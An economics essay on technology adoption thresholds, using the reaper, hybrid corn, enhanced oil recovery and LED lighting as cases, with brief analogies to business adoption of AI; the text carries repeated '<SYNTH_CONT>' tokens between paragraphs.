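The economic historian Paul David used a threshold to explain why American farmers were slow to adopt the reaper, a machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented another in 1834, but farmers did not buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. The McCormick business sold two in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016).

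David argued in 1966 that most farms had been too small. A reaper cost the same on any farm, but the wages it saved depended on how much grain the farmer grew:

threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

If a reaper costs $30 a year and saves 75 cents an acre, it pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If higher wages raise the saving to $1 an acre, the threshold drops to 30 acres. A farm with twice as much grain has twice the break-even price, so the distribution of farm sizes determines the spread of break-even prices.

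In David's account, the threshold fell because railway building and other work raised Midwestern wages relative to the price of reapers, while farms were getting larger. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an undated student paper, reports David's estimates that the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's wheat acreage in 1849–53 and 5 acres above it in the next four years.

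Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, studied Ontario, where farmers took up the reaper about a decade later than in the United States. Pomfret assumed that farm sizes followed a log-normal distribution and calculated how many farms exceeded the threshold at each date, which a comparison with the average farm size would not show. The estimates followed the actual course of adoption.

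Pomfret then estimated what would have happened without each of several changes. Improvements in the machines mattered most. The self-raking reaper, for example, needed one operator instead of two. The growth in farm size mattered second most, and changes in wages and machine prices mattered least. David had ranked wages and machine prices first, which Pomfret attributes to the use of averages.

Pomfret also found a "critical region" in which changes that had made little difference began to have large effects. The same thing happens in the threshold model. With a spread of 1.5, a 10% cut in cost raises use by only 0.4 percentage points when the cost is 20 times the median break-even price, but by 2.8 points when the cost equals the median. Disappointing results from early cuts are therefore weak evidence that later cuts will fail.

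The economic historian Alan Olmstead made the main challenge to David's explanation by showing that farmers shared reapers. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) used a sample of McCormick's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers bought 24% of the reapers in 1854 and 23% in 1859. Other farmers hired out their machines. An 1849 McCormick advertisement claimed that many buyers had earned back the price in a single year by harvesting for their neighbours. By Pomfret's figures, one reaper could cut about 110 acres in a season, so four farms of 25 acres each could together use most of that capacity, even though none was large enough to justify buying a reaper alone.

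Sharing machines changes the threshold for adoption and brings the thresholds of different farms closer together. If farmers can hire a reaper by the acre, large and small farms compare the same hire price with the same cost of cutting an acre by hand, so the model predicts a faster rise in use once the hire price is low enough. Moving a machine between farms during a short harvest season was difficult, and Pomfret found no evidence of sharing in Ontario, though the case against it was "far from proven". AI that customers pay for by use is much easier to share.

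Olmstead also questioned David's numbers, including the interest rate. In 1860 one manufacturer offered a reaper for $135 in cash or $145 in three instalments, which implied an annual rate of 29%. Correcting two of the inputs raised the threshold by about 93%, which Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, confirmed after a critic found an arithmetical error in the first version. With a threshold almost twice as high, few farms could have justified buying a reaper on their own, and the boom of the 1850s becomes harder to explain without sharing or better machines.

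Farm size may have been partly a result of adoption as well as a cause of it. A farmer with a reaper could plant more grain because the harvest would not depend on finding enough workers. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) found this pattern in the later spread of tractors. Larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors, and tractors in turn made farms larger.

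The twenty-year delay also overstates the deployment gap, because the reapers of the 1830s were crude and unreliable. McCormick later admitted that the two machines sold in 1840 were not very useful. The history of the reaper supports the idea that farms had different thresholds, and Pomfret's results show that their distribution matters. That history is much weaker evidence that a fall in price alone caused mass adoption of a finished machine.

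### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn is a better-measured case because American agricultural statistics recorded the share of each state's corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines. *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches's doctoral dissertation, reports that hybrids rose from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Some parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948.

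Much of the apparent deployment gap for hybrid corn in the South was a delay in technical readiness rather than slowness among farmers to see the benefits. A hybrid bred for Iowa often did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Good hybrids became available in the main corn-growing states, the Corn Belt, in the early 1930s, but in the South only from the mid-1940s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) compared seed companies' dates of entry with the density of corn growing and showed that they first entered the areas where they expected the most profit, which prolonged the delay in the South.

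Even after hybrid seed became available, farmers in the Corn Belt switched faster than those in the South. Griliches explained this mainly by differences in profit. Hybrids yielded about 15–20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was larger where yields were already high. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more in total.

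Profit also helps explain where adoption stopped. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share had levelled off at 30–60%, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. This fits the threshold model well, since the seed never became cheap enough to break even on the poorest land.

The threshold model fits the speed of adoption less well. Griliches argued that no farmer in the most profitable areas stood to lose by switching, so if crossing the threshold were enough, Iowa should have switched almost as soon as seed became available. The figures for 1935 and 1940 instead imply a 10–90 time of about 4.4 years, which is fast but not abrupt under the three-year convention. Griliches also tried to explain yearly changes in use by changes in corn prices, seed prices and the advantage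 of hybrids, but the upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing further.

Farmers in areas with poor corn also tended to be poor, so Griliches could not fully separate the effect of low profits on adoption from the effects of low income or education. The western edge of the Corn Belt helps separate them, because adoption was slow there although farmers were not especially poor. Weather may also have affected adoption. *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn* investigates whether a severe drought did, using the fact that it hit western Iowa hard but largely spared Indiana.

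### Why users wait after the threshold

Iowa's farmers did not know in advance that hybrid corn was better, so they tried it on a small part of their land, compared the harvests and then planted more. Almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. Griliches noted that a large advantage takes less time to detect than a small one, which is another reason higher profits speed up adoption.

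Farmers can also learn from one another. A common way to model this is to assume that use spreads through contact between users and non-users:

yearly growth in use = *r* × share using it × share still to adopt

Here *r* measures how quickly the idea spreads. At *r* = 1, use grows at 9 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, and at 25 points a year when it is at 50%. Use follows a logistic curve and takes 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90%, about the same as in Iowa, even if the price never changes.

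An S-shaped curve therefore cannot show whether a falling price or the spread of information caused it. Researchers need other evidence, such as Griliches's comparison of more and less profitable regions or Pomfret's data on farm sizes. Learning can also make adoption slower than the shortest times in the threshold model. If AI becomes ten times cheaper each year but businesses need four years to decide whether to trust it, use will not rise from 10% to 90% in 1.7 years. AI could still spread faster than hybrid corn did in Iowa, because a corn trial takes a whole growing season, while a business can test AI on a batch of invoices in a few days. For tasks whose mistakes take years to appear, testing could take as long as a corn trial or longer.

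Businesses may also delay adoption because they already own equipment. Salter, who published an objection to Hicks's theory in 1960, also explained why old machines survive alongside better ones. The rule is to keep the old equipment until the total cost of the new technology, including the purchase, falls below the running cost of the old, because the money already spent on the old equipment is gone whatever the owner decides.

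Suppose an old machine costs a factory $40 a year to buy, spread over its life, and $60 a year to run. A new technology that does the same work costs $80 a year in total. A new factory would choose the new technology, because the old machine would cost it $100 a year. A factory that already owns the old machine would keep it, because it would save only the $60 running cost by switching (assuming the machine has no resale value). If the cost of the new technology falls by 20% a year, existing owners switch about 2.3 years after new factories do, unless their machines wear out first. If it falls fivefold each year, the delay is about four months.

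Pomfret points out that Salter's rule had little bearing on the reaper, since farmers had previously cut grain with hand tools. It matters more for the tractor, which replaced horses that farmers already owned. Many farms used both for a long time, but Olmstead and Rhode attribute this largely to the limitations of early tractors. Gross similarly found that the spread of tractors remained limited until they could do a wider range of jobs. Under Salter's rule, AI adoption should face little delay where the old cost is mostly wages, which are a running cost, and more delay where AI would replace software or machinery that a business has already paid for.

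A falling price gives buyers a further reason to wait, because buying today means giving up the chance to buy later on better terms. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting. Suppose a machine would save a business $1,000 a year indefinitely and the interest rate is 5%. If the price will not change, the machine is worth buying at any price below $20,000.

Now suppose the price is $10,000 and falls by 20% a year. Buying now would save $1,000 in the first year. Waiting a year would save $2,000 on the price and $500 in interest, so the business should wait. Buying becomes the better choice only when the price drops below $4,000, where a year's delay saves $800 on the price and $200 in interest. At that rate, the price takes about seven years to fall from $20,000 to $4,000. Uncertainty about future prices, or about whether a better machine is coming, can make waiting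 even more valuable.

This kind of waiting delays adoption but doesn't necessarily make it more gradual. If all buyers face the same interest rate and expect the same price falls, each one's threshold drops to a fifth of its earlier level. The ratios between thresholds stay the same, and so does the 10–90 time. A business that pays for AI by use has no such reason to wait, because it can benefit from each price cut as it comes. But it might reasonably postpone an expensive integration project if it expects next year's models to be easier to install.

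### Deriving the curve from substitution

A falling price can also produce an S-curve without a separate threshold for each user. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, consider buyers who divide their purchases between an old product and a new one. The price of the old product stays fixed and the price of the new one, *p*, falls. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two products, then

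quantity of new ÷ quantity of old = *k* × *p*^(−σ)

where *k* depends on how much buyers like each product. If the logarithm of the price falls by *g* a year, this ratio grows by the same factor, e^(σ*g*), every year. The result is a logistic curve, on which the ratio rises 81-fold between 10% and 90%, so

10–90 time = ln 81 ÷ (σ × *g*) ≈ 4.39 ÷ (σ × *g*)

For the new product to go from 10% to 90% of purchases, the price has to fall by a factor of 9 if σ is 2, or by a factor of 81 if σ is 1. If the price falls by 20% a year, this takes about 10 years in the first case and 20 in the second.

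The price may instead follow an experience curve, falling with cumulative production. Narayanan and Pace show that the share then follows a log-logistic curve, which is a logistic curve with the logarithm of cumulative production in place of time. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20% and σ is 2, the share takes almost ten doublings to rise from 10% to 90%. When cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, the two versions give the same curve over time.

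The substitution model is closely related to the threshold model, because a high elasticity has the same effect as closely spaced thresholds. The threshold model with a spread of 1.5 gives the same 10–90 time as an elasticity of about 1.14. The models are interpreted differently, because a low elasticity can reflect many obstacles at once. Narayanan and Pace mention existing contracts, the difficulty of finding information, regulation and infrastructure. They expect some of these obstacles to weaken with time, so the elasticity may be low at first and rise later.

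Narayanan and Pace also apply the model to AI, calculating how long AI would take to win half the market for a task under 27 combinations of assumptions. The results range from 1.55 to 43.28 years, with a median of 8.52. They chose the values to cover a range of cases instead of estimating them from data, so the results are not forecasts. The fastest case assumes an elasticity of 2 and a price that falls about sevenfold each year, which implies that AI's market share would rise from 10% to 90% in 1.1 years. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same price fall, that rise would take 4.4 years.

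Better AI can also be a closer substitute for human work. In another version of the model, the elasticity rises as developers use more computing power, so adoption can speed up even if the price falls at a constant rate. The paper on Jevons' paradox uses this version and finds that AI cannot capture all the spending in a market, however cheap it becomes, unless the elasticity rises above 1. Below that level, AI's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, so a forecaster who measured deployment by AI companies' revenue could miss a large increase in use.

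Narayanan and Pace suggest comparing prices with adoption over time to detect influences other than price. If a product becomes steadily cheaper but its use grows more slowly than the model predicts, regulation or another barrier may be holding it back. Their example is the US tax agency, which in 2023 did not expect to process all its paper documents digitally until the 2026 filing season, although effective image recognition had existed for years. The comparison works only with an independent estimate of the elasticity, because either a low elasticity or an unmeasured barrier could explain slow adoption.

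## Enhanced oil recovery

The adoption models assumed that a technology's own cost falls steadily. In the oil industry, the price of oil changed instead, and it both rose and fell. Oil companies already had ways to extract extra oil from old fields when the first oil shock came in 1973. The real price of a barrel roughly quadrupled over the next decade, then halved in 1986.

### How the methods work and when they were ready

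In primary recovery, a reservoir's natural pressure pushes oil to the surface. As the pressure fades, the company injects water or gas to push out more, which is called secondary recovery. The two stages together recover only about a third of the oil, according to *Enhanced Oil Recovery* (1984), a report by the National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the US Secretary of Energy. Some of the rest is too thick to flow, and some is trapped as droplets in the pores of the rock. Enhanced oil recovery uses heat, gas or chemicals to extract part of what remains.

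Steam thins heavy oil. An operator can inject it into a well for days or weeks, close the well for a few days while the heat spreads, and pump oil from the same well for weeks or months. In a steam flood, the operator injects steam through some wells to drive oil towards others. Carbon dioxide works best at pressures high enough for it to mix with the oil, which then swells and flows more easily. Operators also inject chemicals. Polymers thicken the injected water so that it pushes the oil instead of slipping past it, and surfactants act like detergent to free trapped droplets.

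Steam was the first method ready for commercial use. Forster's *Steam Injection* mentions a field test in Texas in the early 1930s, and *Status and outlook for oil recovery by steam injection* dates commercial use in the United States to 1960, when Shell succeeded with its first trial at Yorba Linda in California. Carbon dioxide followed about a decade later. Global Energy Monitor's *CO2 enhanced oil recovery* lists a test well in 1951, a patent in 1952 and the first commercial project in 1972, in the Permian Basin of West Texas and New Mexico. Chemical methods have no such clear date. The Council counted 14 polymer and 5 surfactant projects in the United States in 1971, but its count includes both trials and commercial operations. Surfactants need a different recipe for each reservoir, and engineers were still working on their reliability in the 1980s.

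Steam was already in wide use before the oil shocks of the 1970s. Thermal methods, which are mostly steam, produced more than 140,000 barrels a day by 1969, according to a 2010 commentary in Energy Bulletin. US oil sold for only $8.50–9.00 a barrel (in 1983 dollars) at the start of the 1970s, but steam was already worth using at that price in California's heavy oil fields.

### Projects, output and the lag between them

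After the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the world price rose to about $20 in 1983 dollars, but federal controls held the average US price to $12.50–13.50. The Iranian revolution of 1979 led to a second jump, and the world price peaked above $35 in 1981. The US government lifted its controls in January of that year.

The table combines figures from the Council; Pautz, Sarathi and Thomas's *Review of EOR Project Trends and Thermal EOR Technology* (1990); Moritis's *New technology, improved economics boost EOR hopes* (1996); and Oil & Gas Journal's *EOR continues to unlock oil resources* (2004) and *Survey* (2014). Most come from the survey of operators that the magazine ran every two years. Output is in barrels a day.

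| Year | Active US projects | Output, all methods | Thermal methods | Carbon dioxide (mixing with the oil) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 159 | 367,000 | 280,000 | 36,000 |
| 1982 | 274 | 505,000 | 450,000 | 21,000 |
| 1986 | 511 | 605,000 | 480,000 | – |
| 1988 | 366 | 638,000 | 465,000 | – |
| 1996 | – | 724,000 | about 430,000 | 170,000 |
| 2004 | 143 | 663,000 | 340,000 (California) | 206,000 |
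| 2014 | – | 778,000 | 285,000 (steam) | 293,000 |

Small changes in these figures mean little. Kuuskraa (2012), in *QC updates carbon dioxide projects in OGJ's enhanced oil recovery survey*, points out that operators report voluntarily. Some of the fall in project numbers came from companies merging several projects into one. Pautz and colleagues used Californian data to raise the 1988 total to 710,000 barrels a day, and the magazine later corrected its 2014 figures.

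Output kept growing for years after the oil price peaked in 1981, even through the 1986 price collapse, while the number of projects fell steeply. New projects followed the price more closely than output did. Pautz and colleagues counted 138 project starts in 1981, 16 in 1987 and only 2 in 1988. A later edition of the same review, *Applications of EOR (enhanced oil recovery) technology in field projects* (1990), raised the 1988 figure to 10 and found 22 starts in 1989, about two years after oil prices began to recover.

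Carbon dioxide projects took the longest to produce oil after they started. The number of active projects rose from 10 in 1976 to 27 in 1982, yet their output fell by about two fifths. By December 1983, West Texas and eastern New Mexico had eleven full-scale floods, eight of them started since 1980, and the Council still expected large increases to take several years. The increases came after the oil price had collapsed, and by 1996 output was eight times its 1982 level.

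Oil output from steam injection took between 11 and 22 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its peak. Output from carbon dioxide injection took roughly 25 to 35 years, depending on how one treats its early dip. Neither deployment was close to abrupt, even though few technologies have ever had such a sharp rise in the value of their product.

### Was it the price?

Several things changed at once around 1980. The government lifted price controls and, from October 1979 until early 1981, ran a Tertiary Incentive Program. The program let companies recover up to 75% of a project's eligible costs, capped at $20 million, by selling oil at the market price instead of the lower controlled price. Companies certified 423 projects. The Windfall Profit Tax of 1980 took 50–70% of the revenue above a base price from most existing oil, but only 30% from the extra oil produced by enhanced recovery.

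The number of projects started with each method helps to separate these influences. The table shows counts from Pautz and colleagues alongside the average US oil price at the well, not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Oil price | Surfactant | Polymer | Conventional steam | Carbon dioxide (mixing) | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $21.59 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 26 | 117 |
| 1981 | $31.77 | 3 | 34 | 40 | 28 | 138 |
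| 1983 | $26.19 | 1 | 53 | 18 | 6 | 104 |
| 1985 | $24.09 | 3 | 40 | 21 | 11 | 91 |
| 1986 | $12.51 | 0 | 36 | 22 | 7 | 93 |
| 1987 | $15.40 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 1988 | $12.57 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The methods with the least commercial promise depended most on the incentive program's subsidy. The number of new surfactant projects fell from 20 in 1980 to 3 in 1981, while the oil price rose by almost half. The end of the program can explain this drop, which the rising oil price cannot. Companies had certified 37 surfactant projects under the program, and the Council found that most of the surfactant projects conducted by 1984 were uneconomic.

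Polymer project starts kept rising until 1984, three years after the oil price had peaked. The Council attributed the interest in polymers to low initial costs and the lower tax rate. On $15 of taxable revenue per barrel, a 70% tax takes $10.50 and a 30% tax takes $4.50, so qualifying for the lower rate was worth $6 a barrel. As the market price fell towards the base price, polymer projects lost both revenue per barrel and their tax advantage. The table may exaggerate even the initial boom, since Pautz and colleagues warn that many of these projects may never have started. Of 38 that companies were planning in 1986, only one started.

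The International Energy Agency's *Whatever happened to enhanced oil recovery?* (2018) credits the 1980 tax with kick-starting the US industry. That is hard to accept for steam injection, which was already producing 270,000 barrels a day by 1976. The tax rate was even lower for newly discovered oil, at 22.5%, so companies had a reason to invest in exploration instead. Oil & Gas Journal's *Independents plunge into enhanced oil recovery* describes a small producer that shelved a project in Wyoming partly because of the tax.

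Carbon dioxide flooding also needed pipelines. The first floods used waste gas from nearby gas-processing plants, but growth depended on natural deposits of carbon dioxide in Colorado and New Mexico. The Midwestern Governors Association's *National EOR Initiative Background* quotes a federal laboratory's view that a ready supply of cheap carbon dioxide drove the Permian Basin's boom. High oil prices encouraged companies to build the pipelines, including one that ran 502 miles from Colorado to Texas. Once the pipelines were built, their owners had good reason to keep them full even when oil prices were low. By the mid-1990s Shell and Mobil were offering carbon dioxide to other producers on flexible terms, and in one case Shell took a share in the field as payment. Fields far from a pipeline could not get this carbon dioxide at any oil price.

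Geology also limited where enhanced recovery could be used. Steam works in shallow reservoirs of heavy oil, and Kern County in California supplied 87% of US thermal output in 1986 and 85% in the 2010 survey. Carbon dioxide can be used more widely. Taber, Martin and Seright estimated in *EOR Screening Criteria Revisited-Part 2* that about 80% of the world's reservoirs could qualify for some form of carbon dioxide injection, judging only by depth and the density of the oil. But a field that meets these two criteria may still be too fractured, too uneven or too far from a supply of carbon dioxide. The Council estimated that, at a constant $30 a barrel, existing methods could add 11 billion barrels to US supply, about 3% of the 323 billion that companies otherwise expected to leave in the ground.

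The Council's estimates also show how widely thresholds varied between fields. With more advanced technology, the Council put total recovery at 27 billion barrels with oil at $30 a barrel and 34 billion at $50, so a price two thirds higher would bring in only about a quarter more oil.

### What a barrel cost, and which methods survived

A company considering enhanced recovery usually asks what oil price would cover the cost of an extra barrel. That break-even price differs between fields, so published figures are only a rough guide. Shell estimated the cost of oil from carbon dioxide floods at $18.20 a barrel in 1985 and $10.25 in 1995, according to Moritis. Texaco's costs for steam-driven oil at Kern River were $6.27 a barrel in 1990 and $4.86 in 1994, though these figures probably exclude the original investment. According to the 1990 review, the perceived average cost across all methods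 was around $30 a barrel in the early 1980s and in the low $20s by the end of the decade. Costs seemed to stay at or just above the price of oil, the review added, leaving little profit.

Shell's 1985 figure helps explain why carbon dioxide floods survived 1986. It consisted of $1.50 for capital, $5.00 for operations, $6.50 for carbon dioxide and $5.20 for royalties, taxes and insurance. With oil at $24.09, a flood made almost $6 a barrel. At the 1986 price of $12.51, it would have lost almost $6 if its costs had stayed the same. But royalties are a share of revenue, and some contracts tie the price of carbon dioxide to the price of oil. If the last two items had fallen fully in line with the oil price, the cost would have been

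$1.50 + $5.00 + ($6.50 + $5.20) × 12.51 ÷ 24.09 = $12.58 a barrel

A new flood would have lost 7 cents a barrel, but an existing one would have made $1.43 because its owner had already paid the $1.50 of capital costs. This matches Salter's rule that an old machine is worth running as long as it covers its running costs. It is generous to assume that the carbon dioxide price adjusts fully to the oil price, but even a partial adjustment narrows the loss. The same contracts hurt new projects when oil is expensive, because carbon dioxide becomes expensive too.

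Steam producers also cut their running costs in other ways. California's thermal output dropped about 5% after the 1986 collapse but recovered before the end of the year, and the year's total of 172.7 million barrels slightly exceeded 1985's. About 40 million of those barrels came from fields where operators had switched from steam to hot water. At Kern River, Santa Fe Energy stopped injecting high-quality steam in 1986 and used a cheaper mix of hot water and low-quality steam until 1990. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Kern River Steam Flood Doubles Oil Production*, the change greatly reduced expenses, but output continued to decline, and the company later resumed injecting steam, in cycles.

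Output from polymer flooding, a chemical method, fell by more than half after 1986, and according to the commentary in Energy Bulletin, oil output from all chemical methods in the United States has been near zero since 1990. It had never reached 25,000 barrels a day. In 1982 the average chemical project produced about 50 barrels a day, compared with about 3,700 for the average steam project. A polymer flood was cheap to start, but the operator had to keep buying polymer, and the flood typically recovered an extra 1–5% of the field's original oil. Because operators had invested little, they had little reason to continue once the oil price fell.

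Because polymers had low initial costs, oil producers were quick to adopt and abandon them. AI that a business rents by the task also costs little to start using, so businesses could cut back quickly if suppliers raised their prices. A business that has rebuilt its operations around AI would be slower to give it up, like an oil producer that has already paid for a steam flood.

The price collapse of 1998–99 was a second test. One Californian producer's heavy oil sold for $6.50 a barrel at the start of 1999 and about $20 at the end of the year. Oil & Gas Journal's *EOR weathers low oil prices* reported that many existing US projects continued throughout. Sales of carbon dioxide from the largest deposit supplying the Permian Basin fell by more than a quarter, then partly recovered. However, Canadian companies suspended several heavy oil projects.

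### Expected prices and the boom that did not come

An enhanced recovery project takes years to plan and pays back slowly, so the current oil price matters less than the price the company expects later. Suppose a flood costs $10 million to set up, produces nothing extra for three years, and then yields 100,000 barrels a year for ten years at a running cost of $20 a barrel. To earn a 10% return, the company needs oil to sell for about $42 throughout those ten years. If oil jumps from $30 to $60 today but the company expects it to fall back to $30 within three years, it should not invest.

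This helps explain why the two periods of high prices had such different results. Around 1980, companies expected prices to keep rising, which the Council cites as one reason they began new projects. In 2004 the Oil & Gas Journal reported that several years of high prices had led to fewer new projects than some had expected, because companies were judging projects by long-term price forecasts. It also mentioned the rising cost of the natural gas that operators burn to make steam. Steam projects gained little from higher oil prices when their fuel costs rose at the same time.

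New carbon dioxide floods did start during the following decade, and their output rose by 42% between the 2004 and 2014 surveys. Total output from enhanced recovery rose by only 17%, because the old Californian steam fields were in decline. Worldwide, the IEA found that enhanced recovery did not take off during the high prices of 2010–2014, and that its share of global oil production was broadly stable at 2%.

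Companies may pass up a profitable project for a better investment. The IEA noted that oil companies had come to prefer projects with fast returns, and that since 2014 the costs of shale and offshore oil had fallen faster than those of enhanced recovery. It added that few companies had the necessary skills. The Council had seen a similar pattern in the early 1980s, when producers favoured exploration. A threshold based only on comparing a new technology with the old one will therefore overstate deployment when a third option is available.

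Early forecasts of US output from enhanced oil recovery were too high. *Projections of enhanced oil recovery, 1985-1995*, a 1979 government report, estimated that output could reach 900,000 barrels a day in 1985 under any of five price paths. Actual output was 605,000, according to the 1986 survey. In 1984 the Council projected more than a million barrels a day from the early 1990s if oil stayed at $30, but the price fell sharply and output peaked at about 760,000. Research also shrank as the price fell. According to SLB, an oilfield services company, many companies severely cut or stopped it in the 1980s and 1990s.

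McMellon's remark that the 2014 fall in oil prices stopped almost all enhanced recovery overstates the damage to existing projects. Kuuskraa's corrected figures for 2012 are 123 carbon dioxide flooding projects and 284,000 barrels a day. Advanced Resources International's *The U.S. CO2 Enhanced Oil Recovery Survey (EOY 2020)* (2021) counted 142 projects and 273,000 barrels a day at the end of 2020, after prices had collapsed again during the pandemic. The remark may be more accurate for new investment.

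Tax policy has since become more generous again. The 2018 version of a federal credit known as 45Q offered $35 for each tonne of captured carbon dioxide stored through enhanced recovery. The maximum rose to $60 in 2022 and $85 in 2025. The credit does not cover carbon dioxide from natural deposits, which supplied 1.3 billion of the 1.6 billion cubic feet that US floods used each day in 2020. It could make new projects near factories and power stations worthwhile, but most existing floods gain nothing unless they switch to captured carbon dioxide.

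Doubts about future prices should hold back AI adoption less than they hold back enhanced oil recovery, because a fall in a technology's own cost is harder to reverse than a rise in the oil price. Businesses have more reason to worry that a supplier is selling AI below cost to win customers, since those low prices can end, just as an oil boom can.

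## LED lighting

Unlike enhanced oil recovery, LED lighting spread while the technology itself was becoming cheaper. The price of LED light in the United States fell by more than 80% between 2008 and 2015, and by 2024 most American homes used mainly LED bulbs. The compact fluorescent lamp (CFL), an earlier energy-saving bulb, also became much cheaper but spread far more slowly.

### From indicator lamps to household bulbs

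A light-emitting diode, or LED, is a semiconductor that glows when a current passes through it. The first LEDs, in the 1960s, gave a dim red light that suited indicator lamps on equipment but could not light a room. Blue LEDs arrived in 1993 and made white light possible, because a phosphor coating can turn part of the blue light into other colours. The first LED devices suitable for general lighting followed little more than a decade later, according to Gerke's *Light-emitting diode lighting products* (2020).

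The earliest LED bulbs for general use were about as bright as a 40-watt incandescent bulb, or roughly 500 lumens of light. The first viable mass-market bulb reached American shops in late 2011, with help from a Department of Energy competition called the L Prize. LED replacements for 75-watt and 100-watt incandescent bulbs became widely available in 2012.

LEDs were ready for indicator lamps in the 1960s, for dim household bulbs in the mid-to-late 2000s, and for most household sockets only in about 2012. Mass use in lighting came half a century after the first LED, but for most of that time no LED suitable for general lighting existed at any price, so high prices can explain at most about a decade of the delay.

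### The fall in price

The Department of Energy paid more than $100 per thousand lumens for the household LED bulbs it tested in 2008. The price per thousand lumens fell to about $50 in 2012 and $16 in 2015. At those prices, an 800-lumen bulb, which is as bright as a 60-watt incandescent, cost more than $80 in 2008, about $40 in 2012 and $12.80 in 2015.

Gerke, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *The evolving price of household LED lamps*, tracked prices at five online retailers, usually weekly, from late 2011 to mid-2014. They report continuous annual rates of decline of 28% for the dimmest bulbs and 44% for the brightest, equivalent to drops of about 25% and 36% over a full year. Buyers also tended to choose the cheaper models. In an early 2014 survey, 57% of people who had recently bought a 60-watt replacement had paid $8 or less.

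LED prices fell by 20–26% with each doubling of cumulative US sales, compared with 14–15% for incandescent bulbs and CFLs in earlier decades. A later estimate that controlled for brands and features was 18%. That is still a steep experience curve, and early sales sometimes doubled several times a year.

LED packages, the components that emit the light, became more than ten times cheaper between 2009 and 2016. They also gave roughly twice as much light per watt, so each bulb needed fewer of them. In *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026), the IEA puts the average LED now on sale at close to 100 lumens per watt, about double the 2015 level. A CFL gives around 50 and a halogen bulb, an improved incandescent, about 20.

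### Payback at home and in a shop

How quickly an LED pays for itself depends on how long it is on each day and what it replaces. Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024), in *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*, estimate that the average lamp is on for 1.6 hours a day in American homes and 10.6 hours in shops. Suppose a 10-watt LED replaces a 60-watt incandescent that costs 50 cents and lasts 1,000 hours, and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The yearly saving is

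(watts saved ÷ 1,000 × hours a year × electricity price) + cost of the incandescents no longer needed

Home: (0.05 × 584 × $0.12) + $0.29 = $3.80

Shop: (0.05 × 3,869 × $0.12) + $1.93 = $25.15

Many shops use fluorescent tubes, which are much more efficient than incandescent bulbs. In commercial buildings, a standard four-foot fluorescent tube uses about 31 watts and an LED tube uses 16, so an LED tube saves a shop only about $7.10 a year. The table shows the payback time for each case, assuming that an LED tube produces 2,000 lumens and costs nothing to install. The 2020 prices are forecasts that the Department of Energy published in 2016.

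| Replacement | Payback at 2012 price | Payback at 2015 price | Payback at forecast 2020 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulb at home | 10.5 years ($40) | 3.4 years ($12.80) | 10 months ($3.20) |
| Incandescent bulb in a shop | 19 months ($40) | 6 months ($12.80) | 6–7 weeks ($3.20) |
| Fluorescent tube in a shop | – | 5.6 years ($40) | 2 years ($14) |

If a shop and a household both want to recover the price of an LED bulb within two years, the shop will pay up to about $50 and the household only $7.60. If the price falls by a quarter each year, it reaches the household's threshold about six and a half years after the shop's. A shop with fluorescent tubes may switch even later than the household, although its lights are on all day.

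LEDs tended to spread fastest where lights were used most. *Adoption of Light-Emitting Diodes in Common Lighting Applications* (Elliott and Lee, 2020) estimates that by 2018 LEDs made up 69% of lamps in parking garages, which often need light day and night. They made up 33% of ordinary household-type bulbs, 20% of the long fixtures that usually hold fluorescent tubes, and 16% of decorative bulbs, which tend to have low wattages and short hours. Hours of use don't explain all the variation. Hospitals kept their lights on for about 20 hours a day, yet LEDs made up only 49% of their lamps in 2020, compared with 65% in hotels and other lodging.

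### Shares of sales and of installed lamps

LEDs made up a negligible share of US sales of standard household bulbs in 2010 and more than half by late 2017. Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards* reports that in 2019 the manufacturers' association NEMA put LEDs at roughly 70% of general-purpose bulbs. That figure presumably refers to sales, because Lee and colleagues' counts imply that LEDs filled only about 48% of the standard bulb sockets in American homes in 2020.

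LEDs' share of installed lamps rose more slowly, since people mostly replace bulbs when they fail. LEDs made up 0.8% of installed US lamps in 2010, 8% in 2015 and 47.5% in 2020, though the last figure covers only homes and commercial buildings. Logistic curves through the first two points and through the last two both give about nine years for the rise from 10% to 90%, which is fast for an energy technology but far from abrupt.

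In the threshold model, a nine-year rise in adoption while the price falls by a quarter each year implies a spread (*s*) of about 1. A user near the top of the range would be willing to pay about 13 times as much as one near the bottom. The real spread may be narrower, because users spent some of those nine years waiting for old bulbs to fail. CFLs made the wait longer because they last for years, and replacing a working 15-watt CFL with a 9-watt LED saves an average household only about 40 cents a year.

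The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026) reports the latest US figures, from a household survey. In 2024, 90% of homes had at least one LED bulb, 63% used mostly LEDs and 37% used only LEDs indoors. In 2015, 4% used mostly LEDs.

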